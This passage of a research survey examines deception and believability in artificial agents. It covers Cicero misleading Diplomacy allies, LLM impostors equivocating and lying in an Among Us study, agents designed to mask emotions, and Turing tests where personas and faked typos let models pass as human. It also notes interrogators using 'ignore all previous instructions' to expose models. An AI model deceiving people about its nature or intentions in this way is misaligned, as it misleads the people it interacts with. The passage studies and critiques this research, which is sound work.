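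Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes "fully autonomous" deceivers from scripted chatbots and language models. An autonomous deceiver reasons about how its messages will change other minds and has deceptive motives. He describes language models as "clueless" about what their sentences mean in context. The distinction between reasoned and unreasoned deception is useful, but his description of language models now looks wrong for capable ones, because researchers can often predict their responses better by treating them as having beliefs.

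In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy. Players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so nobody has to keep a promise. One component of Cicero planned moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero could change its plan after sending a message, so a promise that matched the plan when it was sent could still mislead the ally who relied on it. A commentator quoted by Science Media Centre España found it unsurprising that systems built to do well in games like Diplomacy would deceive, and more surprising that their designers hadn't expected it.

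Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what language models say when a game rewards deception. They ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, each with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2. Most players are crewmates, who win by completing tasks or expelling every impostor. The impostors secretly kill crewmates and win when they equal the remaining crewmates in number. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors hold three rounds of discussion and vote on whom to expel.

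Google's Gemini model classified what the players said. The categories came from a theory of deception between people, and the results were:

| Type | Example | Share of utterances classed as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation, or vague and noncommittal talk | A player was near the storage room but didn't really see what happened | 91.2% |
| Falsification | An impostor claims to have been in the medical bay when it was elsewhere | 2.2% |
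| Concealment | A player says it finished its tasks but leaves out a killing nearby | 0.7% |
| Missing or uninterpretable | A sentence breaks off | 6.0% |

Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the impostors preferred ambiguity to outright lies. They suggest that training penalises plain falsehoods but leaves room for vague answers, or even rewards them. This is plausible, but the classification doesn't establish it. The paper lists no category for speech that is vague without being deceptive, and it reports the same categories for crewmates, who usually have nothing to hide. A crewmate who says it was near the storage room and saw nothing may be telling the truth. Much of the equivocation could be the ordinary vagueness of a model with little to report.

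In a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini's labels agreed with human judgments 86 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent agreement between two people. But agreement about whether a sentence is vague doesn't show that the speaker meant to mislead.

Milkowski and Weninger also sorted the speech by its purpose. They classed 98 per cent of utterances as directives, which try to get others to do something, such as check a particular room. Statements of fact, including denials and alibis, made up 1.7 per cent of what impostors said and 0.5 per cent of what crewmates said. The difference suggests the role had a small effect on how the models talked. However, these labels were much less stable. Gemini classified the utterances three times and gave the same label each time for only 40.9 per cent of them.

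Games with more expulsions contained more equivocation, with a correlation of 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger attribute this to social pressure, with impostors becoming more evasive as suspicion grows. A simpler explanation is that games with more expulsions had more meetings, so the players said more of everything. A better test would compare the share of a player's statements that were evasive before and after someone accused them.

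Deceiving did not reliably help the agents win. Equivocation made up 93.4 per cent of deceptive speech in winning games and 90.5 per cent in losing ones, but the overall mix of types of deception did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.22), and no type predicted victory. The number of impostors mattered much more, and crews did better when they expelled more players.

The result suggests only that more evasive talk brought no measurable advantage over less. It doesn't show that deception is useless in the game, because nearly all the talk that Gemini classed as deceptive was of one kind, which left little variation to compare, and no group of impostors had instructions to answer truthfully. An impostor that confessed at the first meeting would probably have lost more often.

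It also comes from a single model family, released in 2024 and now well behind the best models. Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier work in which models trained to reason were often better at deceiving than at detecting deception, so impostors running on a current model might lie more often and more effectively.

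## Faces that hide or betray a feeling

Unlike an impostor in a text game, which has only its words to control, an embodied conversational agent also has a face, and its designer has to decide what the face should do while the agent bluffs or makes polite conversation. The simplest design shows whatever emotion the agent's emotion model computes. This can be useful. The robot Kismet, for example, played an infant, and its open displays of emotion encouraged people to give it more or less stimulation. But Aylett, Ritter and colleagues (2021) argue in *An architecture for emotional facial expressions as social signals* that many applications need something subtler. Even children of three or four can look pleased with a present they don't want.

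An agent that can hide or fake an emotion needs a step between computing an emotion and displaying one. One part of the program works out an emotion from events and goals, much as Em did for the cat Lyotard. Another part takes account of who is watching and decides whether to show the emotion, hide it or show a different one. The program represents both the computed emotion and the chosen display, so a researcher can compare them. Poggi and colleagues say that the agent is deceiving when it deliberately makes the two differ, which doesn't require it to feel anything.

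### Social filters

In *Social Role Awareness in Animated Agents* (2001), Prendinger and Ishizuka called this step a "social filter". They were building animated characters for Japanese speakers to practise English with, and thought that emotion and personality alone would not make the characters behave sensibly. An aggressive secretary who is angry with her manager will probably hide her anger from the manager, but she may show it to another secretary.

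The filter first adds two numbers from 0 to 3: the other person's power over the agent and the social distance between them. The sum is the social threat, θ. The filter then works out how much anger to display:

displayed anger = δ − (1 + α + θ)

δ is the computed anger, at most 5, and α is the agent's agreeableness, from −3 (very unfriendly) to 3 (very friendly). Results above 5 count as 5. For joy, the formula is δ − (θ − α). A friendly agent therefore shows more joy and less anger, and agents show less of both to a powerful or distant listener.

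In one scene, a very unfriendly waiter called James (α = −3) works in a coffee shop, and a customer orders a beer. James considers this blameworthy and wants the shop's rules respected, so his computed anger is about 4.6. He sees no threat in the customer, so the filter raises his displayed anger to the maximum and he answers rudely. When his manager then refuses him a day off, his computed anger reaches 5. The manager's power over him is 3 and the distance between them is 2, so the threat is 5 and the displayed anger is 5 − (1 − 3 + 5) = 2. Prendinger and Ishizuka describe his expression as neutral, although by their formula he should still look slightly angry. Perhaps their program treats low values as neutral.

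Five people tried the coffee shop. They recognised the characters' roles and noticed when a character broke the conventions, though their explanations varied and included a bad mood and a dislike of the boss. When the characters had no filter, the users still generally didn't find them unbelievable, but they expected some hint of why a waiter would be rude to his manager. With so few users, this only suggests that audiences look for a reason when a character ignores rank.

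### Ekman's four signs

When the filter reduces an emotion to zero, the face shows no trace of it. People rarely have such control, because some facial muscles don't respond to deliberate effort. Rehm and André (2005), in *Catch me if you can*, list four ways in which a false expression can differ from a felt one, according to the psychologist Paul Ekman:

- **Micro-expressions.** The felt emotion crosses the face for a fraction of a second before or during the false one. Trained observers can spot it.
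- **Masks.** A person covers the felt emotion with another expression, usually a smile, but part of the original remains visible.
- **Timing.** Felt expressions are fairly short, so one that lasts a long time is more likely to be false. Surprise is a special case, in which a slow start and a slow end suggest pretence.
- **Asymmetry.** A deliberate expression tends to be stronger on one side of the face.

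All four are forms of leakage, and Goffman would have counted them among the expressions a person gives off. They are less dependable than the list suggests. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues) describes research on the signs of lying as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. One analysis it cites found that only a higher voice and wider pupils were particularly reliable, although combinations of signs work better than single ones. An agent that displays Ekman's signs therefore imitates a theory of how liars look. That may be enough for an animator, who needs a smile that viewers will read as false, whether or not real liars smile that way.

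### A face made from two emotions

Poggi and colleagues built their agent on two of Ekman's ideas, that some features of a felt expression are hard to fake and that the same features are hard to suppress. A false smile lacks the crow's feet that a felt smile produces. Someone hiding sadness still shows it in the forehead, brows and upper eyelids.

The program divides the face into eight areas: the brows, upper eyelids, eyes, lower eyelids, cheeks and nose, plus one area for the movement of the lips and one for their tension. To mask an emotion, it gives some areas the felt expression and others the false one. It has rules for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. For any other emotion, it uses the rules for whichever of these six has the most similar expression, such as sadness for disappointment.

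The agent also needs rules for when to hide an emotion. Poggi and colleagues based these partly on Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, in which speakers choose more cautious strategies as the threat to someone's dignity grows. They studied 21 video clips, less than six and a half minutes in total, in which Rehm and André had already labelled the politeness strategies. An annotator labelled the facial expressions, of which about half were neutral and about a quarter were faked expressions of positive emotion, such as a smile without pleasure. Poggi and colleagues then matched each strategy with the expressions that most often accompanied it, and relied on other experiments when the clips provided too little evidence.

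The agent calculates the threat, *w*, as the social distance minus its social power, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Power here must mean the agent's power over the other person, since it lowers the threat.

| Threat (*w*) | If the emotion is positive | If the agent feels neutral | If the emotion is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | Show it | Look neutral | Show it |
| Above −0.5, up to 0 | Show it | Feign joy | Show it |
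| Above 0, up to 0.5 | Suppress it | Look neutral | Suppress it |
| Above 0.5 | Show it | Feign joy | Mask it with joy |

Suppose the agent has been looking forward to a meeting and the other person cancels it. The agent is disappointed, which is a negative emotion. With some made-up values for distance and power, the rules give:

- **A friend** (distance 0.1, power 0.5). The threat is −0.4, so the agent shows its disappointment.
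- **A stranger** (distance 0.9, power 0.5). The threat is 0.4, so the agent tries to look neutral, but the inner ends of its brows rise and its upper eyelids still look sad.
- **A superior** (distance 0.8, power 0.1). The threat is 0.7, so the agent smiles. The smile has no crow's feet, and the sad brows and eyelids remain above it.

The social filter would only have weakened the disappointment in front of the superior, whereas these rules replace part of it with another emotion. The rules are less convincing for good news, because the agent would hide its pleasure from the stranger but show it to the superior, with no clear reason for the difference. This is probably because a few minutes of video contained too few examples of each combination.

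Poggi and colleagues also wanted people to recognise the false expressions as false. This does not fit well with their definition of deception, in which a deceiver hides the goal of misleading. The character tries to hide its disappointment, but its designers deliberately let some of it show. If everyone recognises the smile as a courtesy, it is closer to open pretence than to deception.

In that design, someone has to specify in advance which parts of the face will leak. Aylett and colleagues propose an architecture in which leaks can arise from the interaction of two processes. A fast one reacts to events, and a slower one takes into account how other people will see the reaction. The face can begin to show anger before the slower process suppresses it, which produces a micro-expression. They call the result a "Partial Poker Face".

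### A film presenter and a game of dice

Rehm and André saw reasons for and against letting an agent's hidden feelings show. A sales agent that reveals its dislike of a product may lose the sale. But an agent that always hides its feelings perfectly may seem cold, and students might sympathise with a virtual teacher that is trying hard not to show how badly they have done. Rehm and André tested only masks and asymmetry, because their animated figure, Greta, couldn't yet produce the other two signs.

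In the first experiment, 29 students watched two versions of Greta, one blonde and one brunette, present ten popular films. Both praised every film in a neutral synthetic voice. One smiled normally, while the other had a lopsided smile with traces of a different emotion, such as the raised upper lip and lowered brows of disgust. The students thought the study was about matching speech to facial movement. Afterwards they chose which presenter better fitted words such as "trustworthy", or ticked a box for no difference.

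More students found the presenter with the normal smile trustworthy (32 per cent) than the one with the masking smile (14 per cent). For "credible", the figures were 43 and 14 per cent. More students also chose the presenter with the normal smile as reliable, certain and convincing. They couldn't explain their unease about the presenter with the masking smile. They rated the quality of the two animations about equally, so they probably didn't mistake the odd smile for a technical fault.

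The differences are all in the same direction, but the evidence is weak, and Rehm and André call them only weakly significant (*p* < 0.1). The percentages for trustworthiness correspond to about nine students against four. If 13 people chose between the presenters by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27 per cent of the time. Hair colour may also have affected the results, because the blonde presenter had the normal smile for 18 students and the masking smile for only 11. Neither presenter had any opinion of the films to hide, so the experiment tested how people respond to the appearance of deceit.

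In the second experiment, two students and Greta took turns throwing two dice that only the thrower could see. The thrower had to announce a higher result than the previous player had announced, truthfully or not. The next player could accept the announcement and try to beat it, or call it a lie. A player caught lying lost the round. Twenty-four students played in pairs, half of them against a Greta whose face showed signs of deceit. Rehm and André told the students that Greta might not hide its emotions perfectly, without saying where to look, and offered five euros to anyone who beat it.

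The facial signs made no overall difference. Students caught 72 per cent of Greta's lies with the signs and 73 per cent without them. The rate of false accusations was 54 per cent for both versions, and the students' ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly.

The odds of the dice may explain why. Players put the higher number first, so a 5 and a 2 make 52. Doubles beat ordinary throws, and 21 beats everything. Each ordinary throw has a probability of 1/18 and each double 1/36. If the player before Greta announces 61, Greta needs at least 62 and has an 8/18 (44 per cent) chance of throwing it. If the player announces 44, Greta needs at least 55 and has only a 2/18 (11 per cent) chance. The next player can therefore work out, without looking at Greta, that Greta will have to lie 56 per cent of the time in the first case and 89 per cent in the second.

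Suppose a suspicious look doubles the odds that Greta is lying and an innocent look halves them. If she announces 61, a suspicious look raises the chance of a lie to 71 per cent and an innocent one lowers it to 38 per cent, so the player should base the decision on her face. If she announces 44, the chance of a lie is still 80 per cent when she looks innocent, so the player should call it a lie either way, especially since anyone who accepts a high announcement has to beat it.

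When Rehm and André went back to their records, they found some support for this explanation. For announcements from 62 to 65, where the odds leave the most doubt, students caught 70 per cent of the lies with facial signs and 53 per cent of those without. False accusations fell from 69 to 52 per cent. But these differences were not significant, and they picked out this range after seeing the overall result. Greta told only 22 lies with the signs and 19 without in the whole experiment, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

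Rehm and André also rejected the explanation that the students had failed to look, because video of the games with facial signs showed that students watched Greta during about two thirds of its announcements. But the same counts suggest that watching made little difference. Students accused Greta after 54 per cent of the announcements they watched and 48 per cent of those they didn't.

Greta's voice may have distracted players from its face. After complaints about the synthetic speech in the first experiment, Rehm and André had switched to recordings of a person, and some players said that an announcement sounded like a lie. The wording could also mislead players, because Greta's lines came from games between people and included slips such as "I have 62, ehh 63", which players tended to take as a sign of lying. Both versions of Greta used these recordings, which gave players cues unrelated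 to the facial signs.

Finally, the students were busier in the second experiment. In the first they sat and watched a large projected head. In the second Greta's face was smaller, and they had to judge the other players, plan their own moves and operate a pocket computer. All 24 enjoyed the game. The voice also changed between the experiments, so its effect can't be separated from that of the busier setting.

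Poggi and colleagues later cited this work as showing that people could tell felt expressions from false ones, even unconsciously. The first experiment weakly supports that claim, but the dice game hardly supports it.

### Seeming alive and seeming trustworthy

People can sometimes use a machine's leaks. In an experiment reported in *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots* (Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues, 2009), a robot picked one of 14 objects on a table, and a student tried to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In half the rounds, the robot glanced at its choice for 400 milliseconds before two of its first three answers. Unlike Greta's smile, the glance pointed directly to the answer, and the 26 students needed fewer questions (*p* = 0.04) and less time (*p* = 0.02) in those rounds.

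The glances significantly reduced the time students took with a lifelike android but not with a more stylised robot. Mutlu and colleagues suggest that a humanlike face makes such signs easier to interpret, but they don't report testing whether the effect differed between the two robots. They also infer that students attributed intentions to the robots, although a student could have followed a robot's eyes without doing so. The robots answered truthfully throughout. Each student rated a robot only after seeing rounds with and without glances, so the experiment can't show whether the glances made a robot seem more alive.

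There is better evidence that small details of a face affect trust. In *Facial Dynamics as Indicators of Trustworthiness and Cooperative Behavior*, Krumhuber, Manstead and colleagues (2007) showed participants brief, realistic facial animations of the other player before a trust game. The timing of the expressions significantly affected whom participants chose to play with and whether they cooperated. Timing was one of the signs missing from Greta's face, so Rehm and André may have underestimated the effect of a fuller set.

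Esposito and colleagues proposed an experiment in 2025 that would measure both trust and human likeness. Their robot, Furhat, would help a student play Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden sequence of colours. In two conditions it would sometimes praise a poor guess, either calmly or with signs of nerves: wide, fearful eyes, 50 per cent more blinking, a slightly higher voice, repeated words and pauses of 300 to 500 milliseconds. In a third it would give accurate feedback without these signs. They predict that the nervous version will seem the most human and will keep more trust than the calm version that gives false praise, though less than the accurate one.

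The proposal reports no results, and its prediction about trust conflicts with the results of Rehm and André's first experiment. The design also lacks a robot that acts nervous while telling the truth, so a high score for human likeness might reflect the blinking and stammering themselves rather than the impression that the robot is uncomfortable about lying. The game's coloured pegs also show the student how good each guess was, so a student could recognise the praise as false without looking at the robot's face.

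People can enjoy a robot more while trusting it less. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a straightforward handover with a playful one modelled on the tricks of Turkish ice cream vendors. The tricks made the encounter more pleasant and engaging, but people judged the robot less reliable, less ethical and less safe. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reviewed 16 studies and found effects ranging from lost trust to greater engagement. These results concern deception itself rather than the signs that betray it, and a robot can be enjoyable without seeming alive.

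So far, there is weak evidence that people who watch an imperfect liar closely find it less trustworthy, and these experiments give no direct evidence that it seems more alive. Loyall's requirements for believable characters suggest that whether it seems more alive may depend on what the audience knows. He wanted a character's words, face and movements to convey the same state, and a smile with sad brows appears to break that rule. But if viewers know that the character has just had bad news and is talking to its boss, the same face conveys one state, an effort to hide disappointment. The students who watched Greta praise films had no such story to explain its smile.

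## How believability is tested

To find out whether a character seems alive, researchers have to ask an audience, and the result depends on what they ask and whom. They have five main methods:

| Method | Who judges | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire about a character | Usually a spectator | How strongly the character shows qualities linked to believability |
| Ranking of rival versions | Usually a spectator | Which version is more believable, but not how believable it is |
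| Human-or-machine verdict in a game | Another player or a spectator | Whether the agent plays as the judge expects a person to |
| Conversation test | Usually a participant | Whether the agent talks as the judge expects a person to |
| Comparison with a real individual | The person's friends, or nobody if researchers compare answers | Whether the agent resembles that individual |

Questionnaires and rankings can measure believability in the animators' sense. The other methods have the advantage that each question has a right answer, but they measure likeness to people in general or to one person. A character such as *Aladdin*'s Flying Carpet can be believable without either kind of likeness.

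### Questionnaires and rankings

*Metrics for character believability in interactive narrative* (Gomes, Paiva and colleagues, 2013) divides believability into qualities that an audience can rate separately. Audiences rate whether a character's behaviour is coherent, understandable and predictable, whether the character is aware of its surroundings and changes with experience, and how strongly its personality, appearance, emotions and social behaviour come across. The list resembles Loyall's requirements but covers what an audience perceives rather than what a designer built in.

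Rating each quality separately helps a designer find a fault. If viewers think a simulated cat has plenty of personality but can't understand why it bolts from the room, the cat needs clearer reactions rather than more quirks. Combining the ratings into one score is harder, because some qualities, such as predictability, help a character only up to a point.

A single rating for a whole performance also doesn't show when believability dropped. *Believability Assessment and Modelling in Video Games*, a thesis, therefore treats believability as changing over time and tests two ways for people to record it moment by moment. Such a record could show, for example, that a character became less believable when it walked into a wall.

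Ranking characters avoids the problem that judges use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 out of 7 may be another's 6. But a character can rank first among five even if none of them is believable, so a ranking needs a baseline, such as the crowdworkers' answers that Park and colleagues included in *Generative Agents*.

### Players and onlookers

*A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) proposed testing whether game-playing programs, or bots, could pass for human players. Hingston turned the test into a contest called the BotPrize, in which judges played the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 against bots and other people. By 2012, judges had an in-game gun for tagging each opponent as human or bot.

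That year two bots shared the prize. According to UT Austin's *Artificially intelligent game bots pass the Turing test on Turing's centenary* (2012), each had a humanness rating of 52 per cent, while the human players averaged 40 per cent. The four other bots scored between 16 and 36 per cent, so the judges weren't simply guessing. They could recognise a clumsy bot, but the two winners matched their idea of how a person plays better than the human players did.

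One winner, MirrorBot, imitated its opponents' reactions. A judge who saw his own movements copied may have felt that someone was responding to him, but an onlooker who could see both players might have noticed the imitation. Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues (2012) argue in *Assessing believability* that taking part can distort a judge's verdict and that an outside observer may be fairer. In *The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship*, Shaker, Togelius and colleagues (2013) describe a contest judged by observers, who voted on how human the play looked in a clone of Super Mario Bros.

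An onlooker can give the character full attention but can't do anything unexpected to see how it reacts. The onlooker's view is what matters for a film or a background character, but an interactive story depends on the player's view, even if it is distorted.

### The three-party Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first used a simple test in which an interrogator chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators judged GPT-4 to be a person 54 per cent of the time. This test is easier for a machine to pass than Turing's, because the interrogator has no person to compare the machine with and can call nearly every partner human.

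Jones and Bergen (2026) therefore restored the third player in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which they first circulated in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to question another participant and a machine in separate chat windows, then said which one they thought was human and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

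The language models were all told to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given background such as recent news. Some were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Weizenbaum's ELIZA was included to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine. The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine, rather than the person, to be the human, so a machine they couldn't tell from a person would score about 50 per cent.

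| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, the model did not significantly outperform a program from 1966. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so the scores show what well-chosen instructions can achieve. They argue that this doesn't undermine the result, since every program needs instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass. But the human witnesses were given no persona, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the witnesses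 might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the person 73 per cent of the time, but they would have done so only about half the time if they couldn't tell it from a person. Reversing their verdicts would have identified the real person 73 per cent of the time, so they must have noticed a difference and misread it. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also seem more human than others. They conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or differs from the interrogator's idea of a machine. For example, some interrogators picked ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

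Few interrogators tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They most often explained their verdicts by linguistic style (27 per cent), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Interrogators were most accurate when they judged witnesses by how directly they handled questions or by what they didn't know. They also did well when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. These tactics were rare, and perhaps only the more skilful interrogators thought of them.

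Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the persona to GPT-5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

### Results from 2026

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail in Finland because models have less Finnish than English text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Each of the 36 participants questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit, and compared their answers. At the end, 17 picked the person, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided.

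The judges did no better than chance, though 36 judges are too few to rule out a moderate ability to tell the person's answer from the model's. The program gave the model the length of the person's answer so that length wouldn't reveal which was which.

The model wrote its own instructions after Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model convincing. It proposed playing an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes inconsistent. This is some evidence against Bergen's remark, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models in his own study could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

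Other versions of the test have gone less well for machines:

- **Reading a group discussion.** In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), spectators mistook discussions written by language models for human ones 39 per cent of the time.
- **Joining a group discussion.** Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 language models into groups of four, where everybody was both witness and judge. After three minutes of talk, participants still sometimes took models for people, but far from always.
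- **Talking to specialists.** Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used climbing slang fluently but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

The largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including conversation, describing pictures and estimating colours. More than 72,000 tests showed a narrowing gap between the AI systems and people.

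Language models now pass the standard Turing test with ordinary judges, in at least two languages, if they are given a suitable character to play. Jones and Bergen list conditions they have not yet tested, including games that last for hours, expert interrogators, higher stakes, and practice with feedback.

### Mistakes, slang and short acquaintance

Bergen said that the models won "because they made mistakes like a human would". If interrogators treat ignorance as a sign of a person, a model that knows a lot of chemistry has to hide that knowledge. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models". Tuning an agent to score well would produce one that fakes typos and pretends to forget things. Those skills are useful for fraud, but they are a nuisance in a tutor and don't necessarily make a fictional character more believable. Elmer Fudd's blunders make him believable because, unlike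 random typos, they are mistakes that he in particular would make.

Slang can mislead judges in the same way. In 23 of the Finnish assessments, judges gave colloquial language as their reason for thinking an answer came from a person; 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In earlier games where people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to, language had been the most reliable clue. A model can talk like a Finn after a line of instructions, while a person usually has to spend years among Finns to learn how. Judges who treat fluent slang as evidence of lived experience are therefore rating style when they think they are rating character. An experimenter could separate the two by giving two characters the same way of talking but only one of them stable goals and a past.

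Judges' beliefs about who wrote a text also affect their other ratings of it. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. Typos and length influenced both the guesses and the agreement, and people agreed less with justifications they thought a machine had written, whoever the author was. Researchers comparing two characters should therefore at least tell every judge the same thing about who or what produced them.

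Short tests favour agents that can't stay in character for long. Eight messages are too few to show the persona drift that Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured over more than 100 rounds, and a five-minute interview wouldn't reveal that a villager eats three lunches. But the evidence on length is mixed. In the five-minute games, interrogators did better against LLaMa the longer they talked, yet LLaMa passed again when they had 15 minutes. In *The Collective Turing Test*, readers' accuracy rose with the length of the discussion up to a point, then fell. More time may help only if the judge uses it to check earlier answers against later ones. In Finland, judges based 9 of their 178 assessments on that kind of comparison.

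### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, and several of the studies of artificial characters described earlier used a language model to do the grading. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested how well models can replace interrogators. They took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games and asked each model which conversation in the pair had a human witness. Overall, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 76 per cent and the original interrogators 55 per cent. The persona made the task harder for all of them:

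| Judge | Correct when the machine had no persona | Correct when it had one |
|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, was the most accurate overall at 89 per cent, and the persona hardly affected it. But it identified ELIZA correctly only 59 per cent of the time, while both language models did so every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

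The comparison with people isn't quite fair. The human interrogators had to run two conversations at once under a time limit, while the models read the finished transcripts. The best models were also newer than the machines they judged, and their training data may have included such machines' output. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a different experiment, in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. The task may explain part of the difference, since Hager and colleagues told their judges that exactly one witness in each pair was a machine.

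Because the audience decides whether a character is believable, a substitute judge should make the same mistakes as the audience rather than be accurate. Human interrogators, unlike the language models, preferred the machines with a persona to real people, so a designer who relied on Claude's verdicts might throw out a version that people would have found convincing. The persona did make machines harder to spot for both people and the models, so the models may be able to predict which of two versions an audience will prefer. They would still need checking against human judges for each new kind of character.

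### Imitating a particular person

A person's friends can test an imitation more strictly than strangers can, because they know how that person talks. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to imitate a member of their team. For each reply, it searched 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations. It also had his scores on a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. The judges were his friends, who didn't know that a machine was taking part.

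One study tested whether a man's friends could tell him from an AI system imitating him. In 20 rounds, a friend chose between the system and the man, and picked the man 13 times. In ten rounds, a friend chose between the system and another friend pretending to be the man, and picked the system seven times. Neither result differs significantly from chance. Friends also did little better than chance when everyone was human, picking the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the system is a good imitator. The system also ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model several generations old.

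The friends' comments are more informative. The system overdid the man's style: it used too many emojis, repeated the same opening phrase three times, and said his "let's gooooo" too early. It also let an insult pass, though one friend said he would have pushed back. Disney's animators exaggerated on purpose to make characters clear to strangers, but friends already know the man and notice the exaggeration.

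A simulation can also be accurate without convincing anybody. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to predict how particular people would answer surveys. An automated voice system interviewed 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered questionnaires, including the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers then gave a language model one person's material, without the answers to the test questions, and instructed it to answer as that person.

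Accuracy here means the share of survey questions on which the simulation picked the same answer as the person. People don't always agree with themselves, so Park and colleagues repeated the survey after two weeks to see how often participants matched their own earlier answers. The revised version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives these figures:

| Source of the prediction | Matches with the person's answers |
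|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recounts that the first version of the study became known for finding that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own. On the revised figures, the interview simulations reach 87 per cent by that measure (69.4 divided by 79.5). But giving everybody the most common answer reaches 75 per cent without any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer's accuracy and people's own consistency a simulation closes. Simulations based on the interview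 close half of that gap, and those based on the interview and survey together close two thirds.

The simulations did worse at predicting what people do. Participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview simulations' predictions were off by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulations tended to choose what would earn the most, and adding more information about the person didn't correct this. In five psychological experiments, even the simulations with the most information exaggerated the effects about fivefold, so a researcher who used them to plan a study would recruit far too few people.

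Wellyanto and colleagues cite a less favourable result from Peng and colleagues, who tested simulations built from more than 500 survey answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between simulation and person was only 0.20.

Park and colleagues also replaced each interview with a bullet-point summary, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking. Accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Yet when the man's friends mistook the system for him, five of the seven said they had relied on the style of the writing. The style that makes an imitation convincing to friends may therefore contribute almost nothing to predicting the person's answers.

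## How truthfulness is tested in language models

To test whether a language model is truthful, researchers need to compare its statements with what it believes. Checking whether its answers are correct isn't enough, because a model can believe a wrong answer, and a misinformed model can say something true while trying to deceive. A tester therefore has to establish what the model believes, then see what it says when it has a reason to say something different.

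### TruthfulQA

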